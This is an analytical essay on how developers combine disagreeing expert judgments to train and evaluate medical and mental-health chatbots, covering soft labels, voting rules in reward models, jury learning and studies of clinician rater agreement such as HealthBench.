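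Presenting the range of views treats both parents alike and tells them why physicians differ. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this. An earlier system used several models, plus another to summarise their views. Deciding which views to include is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. If one physician in five would prescribe antibiotics for every fever, presenting that as one of two respectable opinions would create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which again requires the vote shares.

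A steerable chatbot doesn't have to give every parent a survey of medical opinion, but someone must decide which views it may follow. It is easy to let it follow a clinic's cautious referral policy, but harder to decide whether it should answer as a doctor who rejects vaccines would when a parent asks for that. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to rule out some perspectives.

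Meeting one aim is weak evidence that a chatbot meets the others. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate this in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with a question about car-free streets. Depending on the aim, a tester would check whether the shares of the model's answers match the population's, whether its reply covers the supported positions, or whether it follows the requested priority. Only four of the 29 papers that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria tried to present the range of views, although that aim may suit a divided medical question best.

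### The reliability of a 60% share

Five votes are a very rough guide to how a profession would split. If the five physicians were a random sample, the standard error of the share would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22.

The 95% confidence interval for the share of physicians who would pass the answer runs from about 23% to 88%, so the vote is compatible with most of the profession failing it. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 96 physicians. A panel of five also has a 59% chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by 10% of the profession. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which favours keeping disagreement, also warns that small panels miss part of the range of opinion.

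Perspectivists usually ask for larger panels. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters for yes-or-no questions, and Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers stabilised at about 15. But when opinion is evenly split, the estimated share of yes votes has a standard error of 0.14 with 12 raters and 0.13 with 15. Aroyo and Welty's published comparison also added up the answers for 30 sentences, which can hide large variation in the answers for any one sentence.

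Their better reply is that a majority label has the same sampling error but doesn't show it. If 60% of all physicians would pass the answer, the average squared distance between a five-member panel's label and that share would be 0.05 for soft labels and 0.22 for majority labels. Errors in soft labels also tend to cancel when a model learns from thousands of similar cases, provided that different physicians judge them. If the same five judge every case, the model will learn the opinions of those five rather than those of physicians in general.

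More votes don't help if the developer recruits the wrong people. Five emergency physicians, who see the children for whom waiting went badly, might split differently from five family doctors. Wu and Bodhwani recommend stating whose judgments define the target, and warn that an overall match can hide large errors. Suppose 80% of family doctors and 20% of emergency physicians would pass an answer, and the model reverses the two figures. If the groups are the same size, the model still predicts the correct overall share of 50%. Reporting results separately for each group would expose the error, but the developer would still have to decide how much each group should count.

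Approval by 60% of experts is also different from a 60% probability of being right. All five physicians passed the answer with the dangerous dose of syrup, so its soft label would be 1.

Singh and colleagues blur this difference when they say that a model reporting 60% confidence on a 60-40 split is more valuable than one claiming certainty. One of their examples is a photograph that people might label as a cat or a dog. The animal is one or the other regardless of the votes, so the 60% describes how people label the picture. A perspectivist can reply that the grader's output should be read as a prediction of how physicians would vote. The developer would then need a separate estimate, based on what happened to similar children, for the predictive part of the fever question. For the evaluative part, there may be nothing to know beyond how physicians' views divide and why.

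That reply works only if the votes express considered views, and soft labels preserve mistakes as well as principled dissent. Plank lists separating the two as an unsolved problem, as do Cabitza and colleagues. Aroyo and Welty remove annotators who consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with no one else. This removes people who click at random, but it has the same weakness with minority standards as the Dawid-Skene model.

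Perspectivists can reduce the problem by letting the experts confer before recording the vote shares. When Physician D finds the list of warning signs and changes her vote, the split becomes four to one and the soft label rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The remaining 0.2 reflects only E's objection, which the model can learn without also learning D's mistake.

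## The view that the panel cannot decide and someone must choose a rule

A soft label can preserve Physician E's objection, but the chatbot still has to tell the parent whether to go to a clinic. People who hold the fifth view of a divided panel argue that the votes can't settle what it should say. Every method of combining expert opinions gives some more influence than others, so choosing a method means deciding whose view prevails. They want developers to make that decision openly.

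A rule can produce a label that most of the panel did not choose. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski gives an example from a dataset of Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five people read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Two of them chose approval, and no other emotion got more than one vote. The researchers kept every emotion with at least two votes, so the comment's only label is "approval". Kucharski argues that a model trained on such labels learns at best the rule that the researchers applied.

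### The Borda count inside a reward model

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, contains many such cases. Suppose the chatbot has drafted three answers for the parent:

- **A:** Stay home and watch for warning signs.
- **B:** Stay home, and phone the clinic tomorrow morning.
- **C:** Go to the clinic today.

Three physicians rank the answers A, B, C, and two others, who are more cautious, rank them B, C, A. In head-to-head votes, A beats both B and C by three to two. The *Borda count*, a voting rule, gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so B wins.

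A developer who trains a standard reward model on these rankings is using the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that such a model ranks answers in Borda order if it is trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and can give each answer any score. They call the rater's identity *hidden context* because it affects the comparisons but is not included in the model's input. If the input included each physician's camp, the model could learn two rankings. Without that information, it learns only that 60% of physicians prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C.

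No single set of scores fits these figures. If A is slightly better than B, and B is far better than C, then A should also be far better than C, but only 60% of physicians prefer it. Training has to compromise. The gradient for each answer's score is the predicted chance that it wins a comparison minus the observed share of wins, added up over its opponents. Training therefore settles where

average predicted win rate = average observed win rate

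for every answer. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must follow the order of the observed win rates. These are just the Borda points on a different scale, since each answer takes part in ten comparisons.

| Answer | Borda points | Comparisons won | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 7 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 2 | 20% | 0 |

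This reward model predicts that 58% of physicians would prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. Reinforcement learning can then magnify the error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which training multiplies the odds of B over A by e^(β × score gap). The developer sets β, which controls how strongly training favours high scores. With a gap of 0.31, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4 if β is 1 and about 21 if β is 10.

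B may still be a sensible choice because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour this kind of compromise. Critics say it favours bland answers for the same reason. But small technical changes can reverse the result. Many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before training. The reward model then follows the *Copeland rule* instead, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head votes they win and puts A first.

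The winner also depends on which answers are on the list. If the chatbot had never drafted C, A would have beaten B under the Borda count as well. A would also win if the chatbot had drafted all three answers plus a clumsy paraphrase of A that every physician ranked just below the original. With four answers, a first place is worth three points, and A beats B by 11 points to 9. Language models produce many paraphrases, so how often a model repeats an answer could affect which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, though the developer must first decide how to measure similarity.

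A better voting rule cannot remove every such problem. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule for ranking three or more options makes one person a dictator if it meets four conditions: it works for any set of individual rankings, produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair using only people's preferences between those two. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, conclude that other options must be allowed to affect the ranking of a pair, which leaves many rules to choose from.

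Real reward models can also depart from the Borda order, because their scores for different answers depend on the same parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple reward model of this kind can give a lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. They did not show that this happens often.

Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model gives higher scores to answers that leave it out. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

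### Majority cycles

Sometimes no answer wins every head-to-head vote. Suppose three physicians compare a brief answer, a detailed answer and a cautious answer.

| Physician | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Cautious |
| 2 | Detailed | Cautious | Brief |
| 3 | Cautious | Brief | Detailed |

Two of the three physicians prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the cautious one, and two prefer the cautious answer to the brief one. Whichever answer the developer picks, two physicians would prefer the same alternative. A reward model would give all three answers the same score, as it would if the physicians were indifferent.

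Conitzer and colleagues give a larger example in which three well-known rules produce three different winners. Of 23 voters, 4 rank the options A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A.

- **Borda count:** C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- **Instant runoff:** C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
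- **Ranked pairs:** The majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, A's win over B. This leaves B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so B wins.

A developer who saw the rankings before choosing a rule could get any of the three results.

Another rule is to choose at random. A *maximal lottery* gives each answer a probability, set so that no other answer or mixture of answers beats the lottery on average. For the 23 voters, it picks A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Halpern and colleagues describe a training method, Nash learning from human feedback, that pushes a model towards such a lottery without first scoring each answer. If one answer wins every head-to-head vote, the lottery always picks it, so for the original five physicians it would always pick A. In a cycle, though, the advice a parent receives would again depend on chance.

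Cycles may be uncommon on some medical questions. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle if they all place the options on a single scale and prefer those closer to their own ideal. Answers that differ only in caution fit this description. Cycles become possible when physicians also weigh brevity, detail and tone.

### Voting on criteria or on verdicts

Rubrics raise a different problem because experts can vote on each criterion or on the final verdict. Suppose an answer should pass if it is both accurate and safe, and three physicians judge it as follows.

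| Physician | Accurate? | Safe? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| 2 | Yes | No | Fail |
| 3 | No | Yes | Fail |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Fail |

The answer passes if the panel votes on the criteria and fails if it votes on verdicts. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this paradox in their 1986 work on courts. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) presents a version in which most judges find that a contract was valid and most find that the defendant broke it, yet most find the defendant not liable. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) compares this with a majority cycle, because in both cases every individual is consistent but the majority is not.

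A longer rubric can make the conflict worse. If five physicians each fault an answer on a different one of five criteria, the answer passes every criterion by four votes to one, even though all five physicians would fail it. A model trained on the majority vote on each criterion would learn to imitate an answer that nobody on the panel accepts.

The size of the reward depends on the procedure too. If accuracy and safety have equal weight, the answer in the table gets a reward of 1 when the developer takes the majority on each criterion, 0 when the developer takes the majority verdict, and 0.67 when the developer averages the physicians' rubric scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Averaging avoids the paradox because the total is the same whether the developer averages by criterion or by physician. But it requires giving half marks to an answer that is accurate but unsafe.

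*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) calls voting on criteria the *premise-based procedure* and voting on verdicts the *conclusion-based procedure*. If the criteria have factual answers, a developer can compare the two procedures' error rates. Suppose each physician judges each criterion correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors.

| True quality of the answer | Chance of passing by criterion | Chance of passing by verdict |
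|---|---|---|
| Accurate and safe | 61% | 49% |
| Accurate but unsafe | 17% | 11% |

Voting by criterion passes more good answers than voting by verdict, but it also passes more unsafe ones. The choice therefore depends on whether it is worse to reject a good answer or to pass an unsafe one, and the physicians' votes on this answer don't show which is worse.

A practical drawback of the verdict vote for training is that it does not settle the reasons for the verdict. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that leaving the reasons unsettled may be good enough in law but not for judgment aggregation in general. If a developer records only "fail" for the answer in the table, the record does not identify a fault that most of the panel wants the model to correct.

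Voting by criterion requires agreement on how the criteria determine the verdict. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) describes a committee whose members all accept that a network protocol must be both secure and scalable. Physicians might not accept such a rule. One might pass a slightly inaccurate answer because it was safe, while another would not. Before using the rubric, a developer should ask the panel whether it agrees on a rule. The developer should also keep the overall verdicts, so that readers can see where they conflict with the votes on the criteria.

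### Naming the jury

A developer can decide openly whose judgments count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets the developer choose the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system predicts how each person who labelled the training data would judge a new item. It then draws 100 juries with that make-up and takes the median of their average ratings.

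The choice of jury can easily decide the result. Suppose again that 80% of family doctors and 20% of emergency physicians would pass the fever answer. A jury of seven family doctors and five emergency physicians would pass it with an average of 55% of the votes, but a jury of five family doctors and seven emergency physicians would fail it with 45%. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, so the developer would learn that this decision depends on only one or two seats.

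Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social-media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. They asked online moderators to design 12-person juries. On average, the 16 juries they analysed changed 13.6% of decisions compared with a standard classifier. The changes fell mostly on divisive comments, where pairs of raters disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. Some of the changes may have come from the difference between the models rather than the choice of jury, because the standard classifier was also worse at predicting the average rating of an ordinary group of raters.

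Naming a group doesn't determine which standard to apply, since its members may disagree. The standard classifier's predictions of individual raters' scores were off by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding information about the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding each rater's identity reduced it to 0.61. If physicians within a group vary as these raters did, a jury of "six emergency physicians" could still hold very different views on fever.

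The jury's makeup can also vary with the case. For example, a developer might give paediatric emergency physicians more seats when the child is a few weeks old. This requires recording each expert's specialty when they label the data, and someone must still decide which specialties matter. Gordon and colleagues suggest medical decisions as a future use but tested only toxicity ratings.

### Choosing a voting rule

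Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit voting step before reward training. Several experts rank the same responses, a stated rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. This takes more expert time than asking one expert about each set of responses. An alternative that takes less is to train a model to predict individual experts' ratings and then apply the rule to a simulated panel.

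The best rule for a developer depends on the problems the developer expects. Ranked pairs resists the effect of paraphrases, which the Borda count handles badly. The Borda count also gives experts a reason to misreport their views. If two of the three physicians who favour A pretended to rank B last, B would fall to 5 points and A would win with 6.

Averaging ratings has a similar weakness. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two experts rate a response 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The third expert can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead. Exaggerating this way doesn't change the median, which is 6 in both cases.

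A developer may instead want to protect the people whose view would otherwise be served worst. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but the first has the higher *Nash welfare*, which multiplies together the response's value to each person. With one person from each half, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3.

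One comparison per expert is not enough to apply such a rule. If a panel of physicians splits evenly between two responses, the data look the same whether the physicians are nearly indifferent or strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each expert are enough to distinguish these cases. This requires the developer to record which comparisons came from the same expert.

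Even with better data, protecting the worst-off view is a doubtful aim for an expert panel. A strict version would let one physician who wants every child admitted to hospital set the policy for everyone. Physicians also do not bear the consequences of the policy, so protecting a minority of them does not necessarily protect a minority of children. The college example is different because the students are both raters and users, so protecting a minority of raters protects some users.

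### Answers that avoid a single winner

Some options let the developer avoid choosing one view over the others. The chatbot can follow a stated school of practice, as a steerable model does. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree strongly, which makes it more important to decide who uses which system.

The chatbot can also show both views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using *multi-winner rules* to select a few answers that together represent the voters, which a model then merges into one list. Suppose the three physicians who rank A first and the two who rank B first can choose two answers. A good rule would choose A and B, so that each physician sees their favourite. Picking the two answers the largest camp likes most could produce two versions of A.

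If the physicians disagree because they imagine different children, the chatbot should ask for the missing details before advising. A quick question such as "Is she drinking?" may remove the disagreement. Asking won't help with a disagreement over standards, such as Physician E's.

Abstaining often isn't neutral. A chatbot that declines to advise and tells the parent to see a doctor has given Physician E's answer. A developer can also leave disputed cases out of the training data, but then the model's other training determines what it tells the parent.

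### OpenAI's written policy

A developer can also write down the behaviour it wants and use experts as advisers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes such a process for conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide, self-harm and emotional reliance on AI. The company maps the possible harms, begins to measure them, and asks outside experts to review its definitions and policies. It then trains the model and measures again. It also writes detailed guides, called "taxonomies", that describe ideal and undesired responses.

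More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part by writing ideal responses, rating the safety of the model's responses, analysing responses or giving general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from different models. They found that the new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

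The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI describes this raw agreement as "fair" reliability but doesn't give a kappa or the share of responses that clinicians found desirable. The kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if that share was 50%, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if it was 80%.

In OpenAI's automated tests on difficult mental health conversations, the new model scored 92% for compliance with the taxonomies, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. The score measures how well the model follows the company's policy. It can be higher than the clinicians' rate of agreement with one another because a written policy settles questions on which they differ. Many clinicians could still object to a fully compliant response.

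OpenAI continued this process with GPT-5.1, including mental health and emotional reliance in its standard safety tests before release. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes policies revised with mental health experts and short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations. The experts advised on when the model should create a summary and how long it should use it. The summaries give the model missing context, since a harmless-looking question can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. The update gives no new figure for agreement among clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that physician advisers have now reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, but more reviews don't settle who decides when reviewers disagree.

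OpenAI says that measuring disagreement helps it align the model with "sound clinical judgment", but it does not explain how it chose between clinicians when they disagreed. Its published behaviour guidelines, the Model Spec, set out general aims. Its account describes the taxonomies without reproducing them, so the policy is written down but not fully public.

### The legitimacy objection

Critics can object that a developer has no right to choose. Physicians have medical knowledge but no mandate to decide how much risk parents should accept, and a company has neither. If the company picks the jury or the voting rule, it may be hiding its own preference behind a procedure. Gordon and colleagues describe a related worry about "abdication of responsibility," in which a platform could blame the jury for decisions the platform itself arranged.

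The main reply is that a developer can't avoid choosing a rule. A developer who trains on majority labels also gives some physicians more influence than others, but parents and physicians can't easily see that. If the developer publishes the rule, parents and physicians can at least argue with it. Gordon and colleagues propose publishing the jury's composition and letting anyone test how other juries would decide. They compare this to a legal challenge against the removal of a juror, and insist that the organisation remains responsible for the result.

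This reply is a better argument for publishing the rule than for letting the developer choose it. A parent who can read the rule still can't change it. Conitzer and colleagues would involve the people affected, through representative samples or elected delegates. For fever advice, parents could help decide how much inconvenience to accept for extra safety, while physicians estimate the risks. But someone would still have to choose the rule for combining the parents' views.

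A developer can limit its power by choosing the rule before it sees the votes, as careful Delphi researchers do with their thresholds for consensus. It can also report how often another reasonable rule would have changed the label. When a panel nearly agrees, most rules give the same answer. How much the choice of rule matters also depends partly on how much of the experts' disagreement is principled, because a voting rule is a poor way to correct an oversight, such as a physician missing the list of warning signs.

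## How much expert disagreement is error and how much is principled

Two studies from 2026 suggest different explanations for expert disagreement. Jafari and colleagues conclude that three psychiatrists disagreed about chatbot responses because they had different clinical philosophies, which better measurement would not reconcile. Borgohain and Mariathas find that the physicians who graded HealthBench responses differed little in overall strictness and disagreed more often when a conversation left out information. Neither study can show how much of the disagreement came from individual experts judging inconsistently, because no expert judged the same response twice.

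### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts about problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and varied how severe each problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written each one.

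Agreement was poor on all eight factors, with an ICC of at most 0.556 even for the average of all three raters' scores. Jafari and colleagues report that responses about suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, although their table shows slightly more for responses about hallucinations. Responses about ADHD caused the least.

The best evidence for a difference of standards comes from the factor with the lowest agreement, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". Rater C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Rater A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. In an interview afterwards, Rater C said that they gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

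### Strictness and the agreement statistics

Jafari and colleagues take the negative Krippendorff's alpha on this factor, −0.203, to mean that when one rater scored a response high, the others tended to score it low. But a constant gap in strictness can produce the same result. Suppose the three psychiatrists had ranked all the responses in exactly the same order, and differed only by the gaps between their real averages of 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13. The version of alpha for numerical scores would then be

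alpha = 1 − 1.64 / (1.09 + 2 × variance in the quality of the responses).

Here 1.64 is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same response, and the denominator is the average squared difference between any two scores. If quality had a standard deviation of 0.37 points, alpha would be −0.20 and the ICC would be 0.14. Alpha would be negative for any standard deviation below 0.52, so raters who agree perfectly about which responses are better can seem to agree less than they would by chance.

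Another of the paper's figures, which appears to show direct conflict between two raters, has the same problem. Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the 170 responses that Rater A scored 4, but also to 92% of all responses, so Rater A's score made almost no difference to Rater C's.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) shows how one strict rater lowered agreement on a panel. Four raters scored 449 daily records of chatbot behaviour. On one scale, three of them agreed almost perfectly, with weighted kappas of 0.91 to 0.95. The fourth gave scores about 0.3 points higher on average, and agreement in pairs that included this rater was only about 0.69.

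Strictness does not explain all of the psychiatrists' disagreement. On active listening, their averages differed by only 0.40 points, but the ICC was just 0.295. They must have ordered the responses differently, but the ratings alone don't show whether this came from their outlooks, from missing context or from inconsistency.

Agreement statistics also fall when the items being rated are similar in quality. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), experienced counselling assessors were within one point of each other 94% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.24 because the sessions varied so little. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found an ICC of −0.15 for two experts whose scores differed by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers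 give the same explanation and note that it applies especially to small samples like theirs.

The opposite choice of statistic can make a panel look nearly unanimous. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (Rahman, Badawi and colleagues, 2026) reports that three clinicians agreed on 96% of their judgments of mental health responses, compared with 71% to 77% for OpenAI's clinicians. But Rahman and colleagues first reduced a five-point scale to "inadequate" (1 or 2) and "adequate" (3 to 5), and most responses scored high. If each clinician had called a random 1.4% of responses inadequate, all three would still have agreed on 96%. The paper also reports that at least two of the three clinicians always agreed, which is inevitable with three raters and two categories.

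Reducing the scale would not have made the raters agree on boundaries, though. Rater A never gave a score below 3, so Raters A and C would still have disagreed on at least 92% of the responses.

Low agreement also occurs outside psychiatry and in judgments of advice written by humans. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated advice for people with diabetes. The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.154 for advice from a chatbot and 0.045 for advice from clinicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If opinions about the proper role of AI had caused most of the disagreement, the clinicians should have agreed more about advice written by other clinicians.

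### The reversed harm scale

Jafari and colleagues also argue that Rater C's scores were coherent. They say Rater C saw the responses as both less helpful and more dangerous than the other raters did, which would fit a single demanding outlook. Rater C's average scores on the two harm factors support the claim about danger. They were the highest of any rater's, at 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood.

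The paper describes these scales in opposite ways. The results section says higher scores mean more harm, but the methods section says 5 is the best score on every factor. The scales printed in the appendix match the methods section. On the severity scale, 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means "No foreseeable harm". On the likelihood scale, 5 means the response contains nothing harmful or clearly discourages harmful action.

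The appendix is almost certainly right that higher harm scores mean less harm. The psychiatrists saw the full descriptions on screen as they rated, and all three gave average harm scores of at least 3.9. If higher scores meant more harm, Rater C would have rated the typical response close to the level where death is likely.

Of the three raters, Rater C therefore considered the responses least harmful, and the claim about coherence loses its main support. A psychiatrist can still consistently think that chatbot responses are safe but culturally shallow, but that outlook differs from the one in the paper and makes Rater C strict about some factors and lenient about others. The harm scores don't match the other two outlooks neatly either. Rater A's stated priority was safety and Rater B's was keeping the person engaged, yet Rater A found the responses less harmful than Rater B did.

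The wording of the boundaries scale may also have caused some of the disagreement. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions that it comes from an AI fits half of each description. Rater C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the recommendation.

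The raters would probably have agreed much more if they had been asked two yes-or-no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about the recommendation. They could still have disagreed about whether a chatbot *must* give a disclaimer, which is a difference of standards. The single scale mixes that disagreement with disagreement caused by an unclear instruction.

Asking about one quality at a time helps more with some qualities than with others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 emotional-support responses on three qualities. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, though that last figure is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

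### Stated reasons and actual scores

The interviews are the main evidence that the psychiatrists' disagreement was principled, and they have two weaknesses. First, only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, and the psychiatrists also differed in specialty and had between 4 and 13 years of experience, so specialty, experience or personality could explain their scores instead. Second, the interviews took place after the ratings, when the researchers were trying to explain patterns they had already found.

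Some of what the psychiatrists said also suggests missing information. Rater B said that the same response could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists with identical standards would disagree if they imagined such different patients.

The business-proposal experiment by Lin and colleagues suggested that experts' explanations can also be a poor guide to their scores. Three language-technology researchers and six IT practitioners scored proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. A model then imitated each expert using a description of their professional background. When the expert's written criteria were added, the share of scores the model matched exactly fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The effect ranged from a gain of 2.0 points for one expert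 to a loss of 13.3 for another.

Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is partly tacit, meaning experts can't fully put it into words. They note that the model did worst on qualities that depend on values or outside knowledge, such as innovativeness, where it matched only 4.1% of scores. But random guessing would do better on any scale with 24 points or fewer. The model was probably scoring innovativeness consistently too high or too low, which shows little about whether the experts' judgment was tacit.

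A better test is to compare an expert's stated rule with the responses. Rater C's rule about disclaimers is simple enough to test this way. Jafari and colleagues have released their data, so others can check whether the few responses Rater C scored above 2 were the ones with an explicit reminder. If they were, Rater C applied a deliberate standard, whatever caused the rest of the disagreement.

### How physicians graded HealthBench

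Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025), and each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. Physicians also graded responses themselves, to check whether a language model could apply the criteria as they do. They used 34 "consensus criteria" that apply to many conversations, and recorded only whether the response met each one.

The data consist of 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas define a case as one response paired with one criterion, which gives 29,511 cases. Most cases had only two graders, so most disagreements are one-to-one ties.

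To find out where the judgments varied, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted this model, with 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met":

judgment = overall average + physician's strictness + criterion's difficulty + residual.

Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance, criteria for 15.8% and the residual for 81.8%. The physicians' share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so about two-thirds of physicians would pass between 69% and 82% of the same set of cases. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 points.

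These physicians were thus far more alike in strictness than the three psychiatrists. The question format probably explains part of the difference, because a yes-or-no question about a specific criterion leaves raters less room to differ in strictness than a five-point scale for empathy. Panel size also matters, because one unusual rater can dominate the results of a panel of three but not one of 186.

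Physicians' standards may still differ often. The 2.4% measures only whether a physician is strict about everything, so if a physician were strict only about feverish children, that difference would appear in the residual.

### The contents of the residual

Borgohain and Mariathas equate the 81.8% residual with pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the response being graded. Suppose one response clearly lists the warning signs and another doesn't, and two physicians grade both correctly. The physicians agree completely, but their grades differ between the two responses. Neither the physician nor the criterion explains that difference, so it ends up in the residual.

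The disagreement rate lets us estimate how much of the residual is of this kind. If each judgment is 1 or 0, the squared difference between two judgments is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. Two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, so the average squared difference is about 0.22. The variance within a case is half of that, about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.181. After subtracting the part due to strictness, the shares are roughly as follows.

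| Source of variation in the judgments | Share |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 16% |
| Differences between responses that physicians agree about | 23% |
| Physician's overall strictness | 2% |
| Other disagreement about the same case | 59% |

More than a quarter of the residual is therefore not disagreement. The rest of the residual, 59% of the total, is still by far the largest share, and it contains oversights, missing information, different standards and day-to-day inconsistency in unknown proportions.

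Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would split the physicians, with little success. A model using features such as response length ranked a split case above an agreed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on numerical representations of the full text were no better than guessing. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a clear difference.

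Borderline quality predicted disagreement better, since physicians mostly agreed about very good responses and split over middling ones. The pattern is partly automatic, because a case with a pass rate near 50% has more room for disagreement. A weaker pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own measure of quality. Physicians who share a standard would produce the same pattern, because small errors in judgment are most likely to change the verdict near the line between pass and fail.

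Other evidence also suggests that some items are hard to judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts who labelled texts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that also divided language models. Differences in professional philosophy probably don't fully explain a split that also appears among language models.

### Missing context and medical ambiguity

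The most useful result from HealthBench comes from Borgohain and Mariathas, who compared how often graders disagreed on conversations with two kinds of uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled 711 conversations as containing either *reducible* uncertainty, such as missing context or an ambiguous phrase, or only *irreducible* uncertainty, where medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Graders split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
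|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Physicians are more likely to disagree about the chatbot's answer when a parent leaves out relevant facts, such as whether her child is drinking, but not when she gives all the facts and medical research is inconclusive. In a second set of labels, graders also disagreed more often when context was missing, splitting on 35.3% of cases with insufficient context and 25.8% of cases with enough.

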